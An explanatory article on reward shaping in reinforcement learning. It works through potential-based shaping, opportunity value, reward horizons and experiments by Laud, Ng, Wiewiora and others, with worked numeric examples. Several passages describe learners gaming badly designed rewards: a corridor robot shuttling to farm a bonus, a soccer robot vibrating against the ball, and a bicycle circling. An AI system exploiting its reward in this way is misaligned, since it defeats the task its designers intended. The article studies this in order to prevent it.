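# Turning descriptions of intended behaviour into numeric shaping rewards

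## Rewards, values and the translation problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After acting, the program receives a number called a reward, and it gradually favours actions that bring more reward over time. Reward shaping adds rewards to the ones that define the task, so that the program gets useful feedback sooner. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) describes these extra rewards as given for progress toward a good solution, supplementing an obvious natural reward such as winning a game or turning a profit.

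A designer of shaping rewards usually starts from verbal descriptions such as "stay close to the goal", "pick the object up first" or "don't fall over". A conventional reinforcement learner cannot use words and needs a number for every step it takes. One phrase can become many different sets of numbers, some of which speed learning up, some of which do nothing, and some of which teach a different task from the one intended. Laud (2004) stated in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that aimed to give the subject its first comprehensive theory, that it is not obvious how to turn a general idea of the intended behaviour into meaningful numeric rewards.

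### States, actions and values

At any moment the learner is in some state *s*, which describes its situation. It chooses an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′*, which may depend partly on chance, and receives a reward *R(s, a, s′)*. *R* is the native reward, which defines the task before anyone adds shaping rewards. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

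The learner looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less: *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes a step after that.

For example, a robot might move along a corridor with three states, Far, Near and Dock. Its two actions are "forward", which moves it one state toward Dock, and "back", which moves it one state away or leaves it in place if it is already at Far. Entering Dock gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0.

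The value of a state, *V(s)*, is the expected return from that state onward under the best policy. From Near the robot can collect 10 at once, so *V*(Near) = 10. From Far the reward is one step further away, so *V*(Far) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action value, *Q(s, a)*, is the expected return from taking an action and then following the best policy. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state the action leads to. The advantage of an action, *Q(s, a)* minus *V(s)*, is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would normally do in that state.

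| State | Action | Next state | Immediate reward | *Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | forward | Near | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Far | back | Far | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Near | forward | Dock | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Near | back | Far | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

No action can have a positive advantage under the best policy, because nothing beats the best choice, but some actions can under a worse policy. For example, if the robot chooses each action by tossing a coin, the value of Far drops to about 6.5, and going forward from there has an advantage of about +0.65.

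The two rows for Far matter most for shaping. Both actions give an immediate reward of 0, and their values differ, 9 against 8.1, only because of where the robot ends up. A learner that uses only the immediate reward has no basis for choosing between them.

### Late rewards and the credit they leave unassigned

Someone who knows the corridor can easily fill in the table. The learner starts without that information and can discover an action's effect and reward only by trying it.

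Suppose the robot's first trip goes back, forward, back, forward, forward. It reaches the dock on the fifth action and receives a reward of 10. Three of those actions helped and two wasted time, but the robot gets one number for all five. Working out which of many actions earned a late reward is the credit assignment problem, which Laud calls perhaps the biggest challenge in reinforcement learning. After this trip, a simple learner that updates each estimate only from the next state will have learned only that going forward from Near is good. Its estimates for Far stay at zero until a later trip, when a step from Far leads to a state that already has a high estimate.

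This hardly matters with three states, but sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, become a serious obstacle as the distance to the reward grows. A robot that chooses actions by coin toss needs six actions on average to reach a dock two places away, and 10,100 to reach one a hundred places away. Until then it receives no reward. Even if it walks straight to the dock on every later trip, the useful estimates spread back by only one place per trip. A corridor is also an easy case because it has no branches. Laud's example is backgammon with a reward of one for a win and zero otherwise, where each extra move between a decision and the result can multiply the positions the learner has to consider.

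Chance makes this worse, since the learner must try the same action many times to tell a good move from a lucky one. So does the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them. Laud quotes a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, who concluded that few techniques of the time scaled to large problems and that the field would have to stop making learners start without prior knowledge.

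People usually bring some background knowledge to a task. Someone looking for a room in an unfamiliar building already knows what a lift does, roughly where stairs tend to be, and how room numbers relate to floors. Laud points out that the formal version of this task normally omits such knowledge and gives the learner little more than its coordinates. This keeps the model small but makes the right behaviour much harder to find. A shaping reward is one way to add the knowledge back without rebuilding the model.

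### From Skinner's lever to robots

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. Skinner (1937) described how to train a rat to press a lever, in reply to two critics who doubted that reward alone could account for behaviour an animal never produces spontaneously. The experimenter first rewards the rat for approaching the lever. Once it does that reliably, the experimenter rewards it only for lifting its nose toward the lever, then only for raising the front of its body, then only for touching the lever with its feet, and finally only for pressing it down.

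Skinner had not trained a rat this way when he wrote that. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, reports that Skinner admitted this some forty years later, saying he had been "sure it could be done". According to Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, Skinner first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. The term "shaping" did not appear in print until 1951, in a magazine article on teaching animals.

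That article contains a small translation problem. To teach a dog to hold its head high, Skinner advised the trainer to pick a horizontal line on the far wall, reward the dog whenever its head rose above the line, and then choose a higher line. This turned "head high" into something a person could check at a glance. A year later, in front of a magazine's camera, he used stripes taped to a wall to get a Dalmatian to run up it within twenty minutes. Peterson suspects from the photographs that the dog was jumping at the stripes, which Skinner had meant only as a ruler for himself. This is a guess about one dog, but designers of numeric rewards also find that a learner can start to pursue whatever marks the rewarded behaviour.

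Roboticists took up the idea in the 1990s. Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, wrote that researchers seldom discussed the design of reward functions, although it was perhaps the hardest part of setting up a learner. She thought that putting knowledge of the world into rewards worked, but that people usually did it ad hoc. Her robots had to collect pucks and bring them home, and to learn the conditions under which to use each of four ready-made behaviours (wandering, dispersing, resting and heading home). Matarić rewarded several events along the way, such as grasping a puck, and added "progress estimators". One of these rewarded a robot carrying a puck for getting nearer to home and penalised it for moving away.

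She compared three reward schemes over sixty trials of fifteen minutes each. With a single reward for delivering a puck, the robots learned only the few pairings of condition and behaviour that the reward followed promptly and reliably. These robots also ran a different learning algorithm from the others, so their poor performance cannot be attributed to the reward alone. Still, the pairings they learned are the ones we would expect given the credit assignment problem.

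In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement to train simulated and real robots toward behaviour chosen in advance. A separate reinforcement program watched the robot and rewarded or punished it at every step. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their later book, Shalizi (1999) notes that they avoided delayed rewards because of credit assignment. He adds that rewarding a basic skill, such as following a light, was often not too hard, but that it was harder to reward the part of the controller that chose between skills, since step-by-step judgments had to add up to the right behaviour overall. Even so, he thought that training the robot this way was generally much easier than programming the behaviour directly.

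Skinner's trainer stops rewarding the approach once the rat approaches, so the rat cannot keep earning rewards by approaching alone. In its basic form, a shaping reward for a program is a fixed function that keeps rewarding the early step throughout training. Parr (2024), in the university lecture slides *Shaping*, observes that constantly adjusting the reward may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with a robot. A designer who leaves the function fixed therefore has to choose numbers in advance that work even for a learner that would repeat the first step forever.

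### What the designer has to produce

The designer has a native reward *R* and a description, in words, of behaviour that should help, and must turn that description into a function *F(s, a, s′)*. This function assigns a number to each step based on the learner's state, its action and the state it reached. The number may be positive or negative; Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe an artificial increment that encourages some behaviours and discourages others. The learner then trains on *R + F* instead of *R*. The rest of the problem stays the same, so any ordinary learning algorithm can still be used.

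Laud asks three questions about *F*: how to characterise shaping rewards that are certain to speed up learning, what information they should convey, and how a designer can put prior knowledge into rewards that convey it. His first answer to the second question is that accurate rewards should describe "more than just the immediate gain or loss for taking an action". In the corridor, for example, the immediate gain at Far is zero whichever way the robot goes, so a useful number has to reflect how much better off the robot is for having moved. Laud calls the ideal version of that number opportunity value.

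A translation of any description must meet two requirements. The feedback must be accurate and early enough for the learner to tell a good action from a bad one without waiting for the end of the episode. The translation must also preserve the original task, so that a policy that is best under *R + F* is also best under *R* alone. Parr's slides list nearly the same requirements: the optimal policy should stay the same, and the new problem should be easier to solve in some way.

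Laud warns that learning quickly and learning something useful are often at odds. He notes that a designer can easily speed up learning by choosing an action at random and attaching an enormous reward to it, but the learner will settle on that action almost at once and learn nothing of value. In realistic failures, the reward looks more reasonable at first. Parr describes a soccer robot with an added reward for getting the ball, which may end up vibrating against the ball to collect the reward for each touch and never shoot. In another of his examples, a learner rewarded for balancing a bicycle may ride in circles.

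In the corridor, a designer might translate "keep moving toward the dock" into a bonus each time the robot goes from Far to Near, with nothing added anywhere else. With a bonus of 1, a single step from Far now distinguishes forward from back, which the native reward could not do, and the best policy is still to drive straight to the dock, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a bonus of 3, driving straight to the dock from Far returns 3 + 9 = 12, but shuttling between Far and Near forever, collecting the bonus on every second step, returns 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + ..., or about 15.8, so the best policy never docks.

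Both bonuses are faithful to the phrase "keep moving toward the dock", but above a bonus of about 2.1, turning back at Near to collect it again is worth more than the reward of 10 for docking. The phrase does not determine that limit. Calculating it requires the size of the native reward, the discount factor and a map of the corridor, most of which a designer facing a harder task will not have.

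## What a shaping reward must tell the learner

A learner can receive accurate reports of its immediate gains and losses and still rank its actions wrongly. Suppose that in state A it can either take a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or pay a toll, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to state B. From B it moves to C for a reward of 0, and from C it collects a reward of 10 and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

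Working backwards gives *V*(C) = 10 and *V*(B) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Paying the toll is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and taking the coin is worth 1, so *V*(A) = 7.1. The toll is therefore worth 6.1 more than the coin, although its immediate reward is 2 lower. A shaping reward that only enlarged the immediate gains and losses would push the learner harder toward the coin.

### Opportunity value

The immediate rewards don't include how the learner's prospects change when it moves. Laud calls this change the opportunity value of a step and defines it as γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), which is the new state's value discounted by one step, minus the old state's value. Both values come from the native task under its best policy, and a state that ends the episode has value 0.

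| Step | Native reward | Opportunity value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, take the coin | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 7.1 = −7.1 | −6.1 |
| A, pay the toll | −1 | 0.9 × 9 − 7.1 = 1.0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| C to the end | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The last column is the advantage of each action, since the native reward plus γ*V*(*s′*) is *Q*(*s, a*). If an action's next state is random, the sum varies between tries, but its average is still the advantage. A learner that receives these sums can distinguish the toll from the coin after trying each once, without reaching C.

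The bottom row shows that the opportunity value is misleading by itself. The step that earns the 10 has an opportunity value of −10, because nothing remains to be earned afterwards. Only the sum of the native reward and the opportunity value is a correct measure of a step, so the designer adds the opportunity value to the native reward instead of replacing it.

### Shaping by differences in potential

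Opportunity value belongs to a wider family of shaping rewards. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is, and sets

*F*(*s, a, s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

This is potential-based shaping, and opportunity value is the case in which Φ equals *V*. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the method to reinforcement learning and proved its main property. Lecture notes also titled *Reward Shaping* (last updated in 2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

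The formula fixes the bonus of 3 that kept the corridor robot shuttling between Far and Near. If the designer sets Φ(Far) = 0 and Φ(Near) = 3.33, moving from Far to Near still adds 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, but moving back subtracts 3.33. A round trip from Far therefore adds 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0. Entering the dock, which has a potential of 0, also subtracts 3.33, so the straight drive returns 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 3.33) = 9, the same as without shaping.

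In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They report that they had rewarded it for driving toward the goal but had not punished it for driving away, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

### Why the best policies survive

The effect of a potential on a whole episode is easy to calculate. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

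[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁), which the second subtracts, and the second adds γ²Φ(*s*₂), which the third subtracts, so only γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. Over *n* steps, this telescoping sum comes to γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀), whatever happened in between.

In an episode that never ends, γⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the first term, γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ), disappears as long as the potentials are bounded. The shaping then adds −Φ(*s*₀) to the return of every policy. The learner does not choose its starting state, so its actions cannot change this amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses this as a short proof that the best policies stay the same. The paper compares the result with physics, where the energy needed to move against a force such as gravity depends on the start and end points, not the route.

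The coin and the toll show the same thing in an episode that does end. With Φ = *V*, the coin route collects shaping of −7.1 in one step. The toll route collects 1.0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−10), which is also −7.1. The native returns of 1 and 7.1 become −6.1 and 0. Shaping leaves the gap between them at 6.1 but changes when the learner finds out about it.

Ng and colleagues' theorem states that, for any potential Φ, a policy is best under *R + F* if and only if it is best under *R*. Klassen's slides prove this from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action equals its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(*s′*) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with *Q*(*s, a*) − Φ(*s*) in place of *Q*(*s, a*). Shaping therefore lowers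 the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cannot change their order.

The same subtraction applies to every policy, so a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls 0.5 short in the native one. This matters because training usually stops at a good policy rather than a perfect one.

### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. A bonus outside this family may be harmless in a particular task, but it is not guaranteed to be harmless in every task.

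In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for moving from Far to Near, with nothing added elsewhere, does not fit any potential. The robot's best policy was still to dock, but only because the reward for docking happened to be large enough. If that reward were 4 instead of 10, repeatedly turning back at Near to collect the bonus would be worth about 4.7, and the same bonus would keep the robot away from the dock.

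The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which action leads where, so a step from any state to any other must count as possible. Designers usually know more. Someone who builds a reward for a robot in a grid of rooms may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot cannot jump across the building. Jenner and colleagues found that such knowledge often does not allow other kinds of safe shaping. They describe the designer's knowledge as a list of steps that might be possible. Suppose that wherever the list allows two different next states from the same state, it also allows different actions to lead to them. Then a bounded potential is still the only addition that preserves the best policies for every native reward and every set of dynamics that fits the list.

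The corridor meets this condition even when the designer has a complete map of it, so the designer could not have known from the map alone that a bonus of 1 was safe.

### Potentials where an episode ends

When an episode stops after *N* steps, its total shaped reward includes the term γᴺΦ(*s_N*), which depends on where the learner ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can mislead the learner, using an example with two goals that can each be reached in one step. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first goal and 109 for the second, so the learner chooses the goal with no reward. The ranking is wrong for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

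Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. The shaping then adds −Φ(*s*₀) to every episode's return, as in the endless case. A large negative reward on the last step, like the −3.33 on entering the dock, cancels the shaping reward gained by reaching states with high potential.

Grześ had earlier proposed a different fix, making the last shaping reward zero. It fails because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves the potential of the state just before the end, which can differ between routes just as the goals' potentials did. He also points out that Ng and colleagues had dealt with the shaping rewards given *in* goal states but not with the potentials *of* goal states. Shaping rewards given in a goal state hardly matter, since no action takes place there, but the goal state's potential enters the reward for the step that reaches it.

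The condition also covers episodes that a designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The state the learner occupies at the cut-off needs a potential of zero for that episode, though it can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. In a task with several possible endings, the final states are the only ones where a high potential can change which policy is optimal, and a designer who thinks of the goal as the most promising state will want to give it the highest potential.

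### Loops are not free

With potential-based shaping, a learner gains nothing by going round in a loop when γ = 1, but this common explanation of the method is generally false with discounting. Over a loop of *n* steps that starts and ends in state *s*, the discounted shaping rewards add up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(*s*). With γ < 1, this is zero only if Φ(*s*) is zero, as it was for the repaired corridor loop that began at Far. Counted from Near, where the potential is 3.33, the total for the same two steps is −0.63.

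Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the popular explanation that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. When γ is below 1, a loop through states with positive potentials loses shaping reward, but a loop through states with negative potentials gains it, so the claim fails there. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses negative distances as potentials, with −10 for Far, −5 for Near and 0 for Dock. With γ = 0.9, the action "back" at Far leaves the robot where it is and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 every time.

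This does not contradict the theorem. A robot that stands at Far forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. A robot that drives straight to the dock collects 5.5 and then 5, which also comes to 10 after discounting the second reward. Both receive the same total shaping reward, −Φ(Far), so the native reward determines which behaviour is better. Potential-based shaping fixes the total shaping reward over the episode, but the shaping reward for a single step or loop can be positive or negative.

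These local gains and losses do matter, however, for a learner early in training, because it has seen only single steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when the sign of the shaping reward contradicts the change in potential. With γ = 0.99, a step that improves the potential from 100 to 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, which slightly punishes progress. With negative potentials, a small step in the wrong direction can earn a positive reward. No continuous potential avoids both errors.

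### A potential is a first guess at the values

Wiewiora's paper shows how much information a potential can give a learner. Its result concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of *Q*(*s, a*) for every state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate partway toward the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The initial estimates are often zero.

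One such learner might receive shaping rewards based on Φ, while a second receives none but starts with each estimate higher by Φ(*s*). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. This is because each update compares the estimate for the next state with the estimate for the present one. The shaping reward adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to that comparison for the first learner, and the higher starting estimates add the same amount for the second. By induction, their estimates in a given state differ by Φ(*s*) throughout training.

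That difference is the same for every action in the state, so any rule that chooses by comparing actions will behave identically in both learners. Wiewiora notes that this includes nearly all the rules in use, such as taking the action with the highest estimate, or doing so most of the time and acting at random otherwise.

The coin and the toll show the equivalence at work. Let the estimates start at zero and let each update go all the way to its target. One trial of each action then gives three different pictures:

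| Learner | Estimate for the coin | Estimate for the toll |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, starts at 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shaping with Φ = *V*, starts at 0 | −6.1 | 0 |
| No shaping, starts at *V* | 1 | 7.1 |

The plain learner prefers the coin. The other two prefer the toll, by 6.1 in each case.

A potential therefore gives the learner the same information as an initial guess at each state's value, which experience gradually overwrites. Before the learner has tried anything in A, the guess doesn't favour either action, because both start with equal values. It helps once the learner has taken an action and can see which state followed. Advice such as "turn left here" names an action rather than a state, so it needs potentials defined on actions, which a later section covers.

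Wiewiora concluded that in a task with a manageable list of states, a designer may as well set the learner's starting value estimates instead of adding a shaping reward. His proof covers a fixed potential, and he extends the result to related algorithms. With continuous states, the potential may still be useful because it can take any form, even if the learner represents states crudely. Müller and Kudenko add that choosing the starting estimates of a deep neural network can be difficult, and a shaping reward makes this unnecessary.

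### When a perfect potential teaches slowly

The equivalence also explains how shaping can fail even when the theorem holds. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner the ideal potential, Φ = *V*, on a 25 by 25 grid with a single reward at the goal. Every best action then earned a shaped reward of zero, and every other action earned less. When all the learner's estimates started at 1, or all at −1, it did not settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. When they started at zero, it learned quickly but took a long time to become stable. Starting them very slightly below zero removed that problem.

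This happens because, when all the estimates start at the same number *Q*₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)*Q*₀. With γ = 0.9 and a start of 1, that threshold is 0.1. Even the best action has a reward of only zero, so the learner lowers the estimate of whatever it tries and moves on to something untried. With a start of −1, the threshold is −0.1. An action that is 0.05 worse than the best has a reward of −0.05, which is above the threshold, so its estimate rises above the untried ones and the learner repeats it until a random choice turns up something better.

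Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every state that does not end an episode. The constant changes every shaping reward before the final step by the same amount and keeps the order of the states, and the designer can choose it to bring the threshold to zero. But potentials at the end of an episode must remain zero, so the final shaping reward changes by the full constant, which pushes the learner toward all endings or away from all of them. Müller and Kudenko consider the method less suitable where episodes are short or where the learner must tell a good ending from a bad one.

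A designer has to check more than how the potential ranks the states, because with the same ranking a learner can learn quickly or hardly at all, depending on its initial estimates.

### Scaling the ideal reward

Laud's version of opportunity value includes a scaling factor *k*, greater than zero:

*F*(*s, a, s′*) = *k*[γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)] + (*k* − 1)*R*(*s, a, s′*).

With *k* = 1 this is plain opportunity value. For other values, the second term keeps the total simple. Adding the native reward gives *k* times [*R* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)], where the bracketed expression is the number in the last column of the first table. With *k* = 10, the toll still earns 0 and the coin earns −61.

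Scaled opportunity value includes *R*, so it is no longer purely potential-based, but it still does not change which policy is best. The learner in effect receives the native reward multiplied by *k*, plus shaping from the potential *kV*, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy the same.

Laud proved that a learner with this reward needs to look only one step ahead to rank its actions. He calls this delay a reward horizon of one, which the next section examines. The proof allows for a small error in how the learner judges actions in the shaped task. That error does 1/*k* as much harm in the native task, so the harm shrinks as *k* grows. His definition allows enough error for the proof to hold for any *k* of at least 0.5.

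He tested *k* = 1, 2 and 10 with Q-learning on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Every step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the far corner gave a little over 645. To make the task harder, he drew the starting estimates at random from between −75 and 75, instead of the −1 to 1 he used in his other grid experiments. After two million training actions, all three shaped learners were within a few hundred steps of the best performance. The unshaped learner took about nineteen million actions to first reach the goal in under 5,000 steps. Learning was faster with larger values of *k*.

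The experiment supports the explanation that a large *k* helps a learner overcome bad starting estimates, but not Laud's broader suggestion that scaling also helps when actions have random effects. Q-learning does the same arithmetic at any scale, so if the rewards and the starting estimates all grow tenfold, the learner behaves exactly as before. Multiplying only the rewards by ten is therefore the same as dividing the starting errors by ten, and estimates spread between −75 and 75 become as harmless as estimates spread between −7.5 and 7.5. The variation caused by random effects grows with the rewards, so scaling does not reduce its relative size. A large *k* helps much less when the starting estimates are already good.

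### Needing the answer in advance

Opportunity value requires the true value of every state, and a designer who had those values would hardly need a learner. Laud writes that they are almost enough to compute the best policy directly, with only the transition probabilities missing, and that opportunity value "cannot be used for any interesting application". He could use it in his grid experiment because he could supply the values himself. He offers it as proof that helpful shaping exists for any nontrivial task, and as a target for rewards built from weaker knowledge.

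A shaping reward can miss this target and still help, as the coin and the toll suggest. Suppose the designer has only a rough estimate, Φ(B), of B's value. After one step the learner compares −1 + 0.9Φ(B) for the toll with 1 for the coin, since Φ(A) appears in both and cancels. The toll scores higher whenever Φ(B) is above about 2.2. The true value is 9, so the designer could underestimate B by three-quarters and the first comparison would still favour the toll.

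Ordinary reasoning about a task can give a rough estimate of a state's value. For a grid in which moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time and each step earned a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues reasoned that an attempt to move toward the goal gains about 0.8 of a square, so they estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. This estimate requires only the distance and the success rate of the robot's moves, and can be made without first solving the task.

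Even if the guess is too poor to rank the actions, the theorem guarantees that the best policies stay the same, provided the potential is zero where episodes end. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this to learn a potential from the judgments of small, cheap models that compare pictures of the task and often err. They argue that mistaken judgments can only reduce the gain in learning speed. Such mistakes don't change which policy is best, but Müller and Kudenko's own earlier grid runs, with a perfect potential and the wrong starting estimates, show that a learner with limited training may not reach that policy.

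How long an error lasts depends on the potentials of later states. If the designer sets Φ(B) at 2, the toll route scores −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 after one step, which is less than the coin's score, so a learner that looks one step ahead chooses the coin. Over two steps, Φ(B) cancels out of the sum. If Φ(C) is a reasonable 9, the toll route then scores −1 + 0.81 × 9, or about 6.3, and a learner that looks two steps ahead pays the toll.

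## How soon accurate feedback reaches the learner

With the poor estimate for B, the learner had to look two steps ahead to see that the toll beats the coin. Without shaping, it would have to look three steps ahead, because the reward of 10 comes on the third step. With the true values as potentials, it would have to look only one step ahead. Laud calls this number of steps the reward horizon and argues that shaping speeds up learning by reducing it.

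His formal definition compares two scores for an action. *Q_H*(*s, a*) is the highest expected total reward over *H* steps that begin with action *a*, and *V_H*(*s*) is the highest such total for any first action. *Q* and *V* without the subscript cover the whole task. A task has a reward horizon of *H* if, in every relevant state, an action that satisfies

*V_H*(*s*) − *Q_H*(*s, a*) ≤ ε

also satisfies

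*V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s, a*) ≤ 2ε.

In words, an action that is nearly the best over *H* steps is also nearly the best over the whole task. Because the learner works from samples, Laud lets the first condition fail with probability δ and the second with probability 2δ. The relevant states are all those that one near-optimal policy can reach from the start, which Laud calls a critical region. He gives the example of a tennis player, who does not practise returning a smash while facing backwards.

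### Ten steps from the dock

Suppose the corridor robot starts at cell 0 and the dock is at cell 10, with the same reward of 10 for docking and γ = 0.9. From the start, a lookahead of fewer than ten steps gives a total reward of zero in both directions, so the reward horizon is ten.

Now the designer gives cells 0, 3, 6 and 9 their true values, 3.87, 5.31, 7.29 and 10, as potentials. Each cell in between gets the potential of the last marked cell behind it, and the dock gets zero. Every step among cells 0, 1 and 2 then earns −0.39, whichever way the robot goes, while the step from cell 2 to cell 3 earns +0.91. The robot needs to look three steps ahead from the start to find a difference in reward, but only one or two steps ahead from any other cell.

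The robot has to use the shorter look where it suffices. From cell 2, it can go forward three times, or back once and then forward twice. Both routes end among cells 3 to 5, so their three-step totals are equal even though the second route wastes time.

The tolerance ε can also be too loose. Going back at cell 0 wastes one step and lowers the return by 0.39, so it would count as acceptable with 2ε = 0.4, yet a robot that did it every time would never dock. Laud's learning algorithm therefore allows a much smaller error in each state than in the finished policy. With γ = 0.9 and long episodes, the error allowed per state is about one-fiftieth of that allowed in the finished policy.

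### A short horizon in the wrong task

A designer can easily produce a short horizon. Adding 100 to the reward for taking the coin makes the coin the best choice in the shaped task, and a learner that looks one step ahead takes it. The shaped task therefore has a horizon of one, but the learner earns a native return of 1 instead of 7.1.

Laud therefore distinguishes having a low horizon from inducing one. A shaping reward induces a horizon of *H* if an action that scores well over *H* steps of the shaped task is also nearly the best over the whole *native* task. The two definitions are otherwise the same.

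Opportunity value, the ideal shaping reward from the previous section, induces a horizon of one. Over *n* steps the shaping rewards telescope to γⁿ*V*(*s*ₙ) − *V*(*s*₀), so the total shaped reward is

[native rewards along the way + γⁿ*V*(*s*ₙ)] − *V*(*s*₀).

The bracket is the return from following this path for *n* steps and then acting as well as possible. Its highest expected value after a first action *a* is *Q*(*s*₀, *a*). Subtracting *V*(*s*₀) keeps the gaps between actions the same as in the native task. This holds for any *n*, including *n* = 1.

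### Horizon-Learn

To connect the horizon with learning time, Laud designed an algorithm called Horizon-Learn, which takes *H* as an input:

1. The learner acts until it reaches a state that it has not yet marked as known.
2. There it tries every possible *H*-step policy many times, coming back to the state in later episodes, and records the total rewards.
3. When it has enough trials, it picks the policy with the highest average, stores only that policy's first action, and marks the state as known.
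4. In known states it always takes the stored action. This carries it along a good route to new states, and it stops once enough episodes in a row have visited only known states.

The second step requires the most trials. In the deterministic corridor, where the robot chooses between two actions, there are 2 to the power *H* plans to try from each state. That is 1,024 plans for a horizon of ten, eight for three, and two for one. The number of trials per plan also grows with the square of *H*.

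Laud's bound on the total number of episodes multiplies this quantity by the number of states the learner must get to know, with some logarithmic factors. The bound also grows if one of those states is hard to reach. It does not include the size of the whole state space, so a learner with a short horizon can ignore most of a large task if a good policy visits only a small part of it.

The proof can undercount policies when actions have random effects. If each action can lead to at most *b* next states and there are |*A*| actions, Laud puts the number of *H*-step policies at *b*^(*H*−1)|*A*|^*H*. This formula counts the branches of the tree of possible events, but a policy has to name an action for every state that chance might produce. With four actions and four possible results for each, there are 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-step policies, while the formula gives 64. The bound as written therefore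 holds for tasks without chance but is too low for many random ones.

A learner can avoid trying whole policies by estimating where each action leads and calculating the rest. Laud suggests a variant of this kind because sampling grid cells instead of policies could allow learning in polynomial time. With four directions of movement, only 2*H*² + 2*H* + 1 cells lie within *H* steps, which is 25 for a horizon of three and 221 for a horizon of ten. However, it would be harder to decide when a state is known.

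Horizon-Learn also needs someone to supply *H*. A designer who does not know *H* can try values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but then needs a separate test of whether the resulting policy is good enough.

### Stretching the horizon on a grid

Laud expected the horizon to affect other algorithms too, and tested this with Q-learning on the same 100 by 100 grid he used for opportunity value, where the goal is 198 moves from the start. He divided the grid into diagonal bands *H* moves wide and gave each cell the lowest true value in its band, except for the goal and cells whose distance from the start was an exact multiple of *H*, which kept their own true values. Within a band the shaping rewards were small and the same in every direction, so a learner at the start had to make at least *H* moves before it got useful feedback.

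He tried horizons from 1 to 198 with γ = 0.99 and averaged 100 training runs for each. He counted a learner as finished when three successive policies averaged fewer than 300 steps to the goal. Learning generally took longer as the horizon grew:

| Reward horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| about 12 | finished after about 800,000 training actions |
| about 34 | finished after about 3.5 million training actions |
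| 198 | behaved almost like a learner without shaping |

Finishing times rise more slowly beyond a horizon of about 100, and some of the learning curves past that point cross. Laud attributes this to the shape of the grid. Beyond 99 moves, the diagonal bands reach the top and right walls, so each extra move adds fewer cells and the lowest value in the first band rises quickly. Reaching the end of that band takes longer but brings considerably more reward.

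His test of opportunity value also supports this, since the shaped learners in it had a horizon of one and learned far faster than the unshaped learner.

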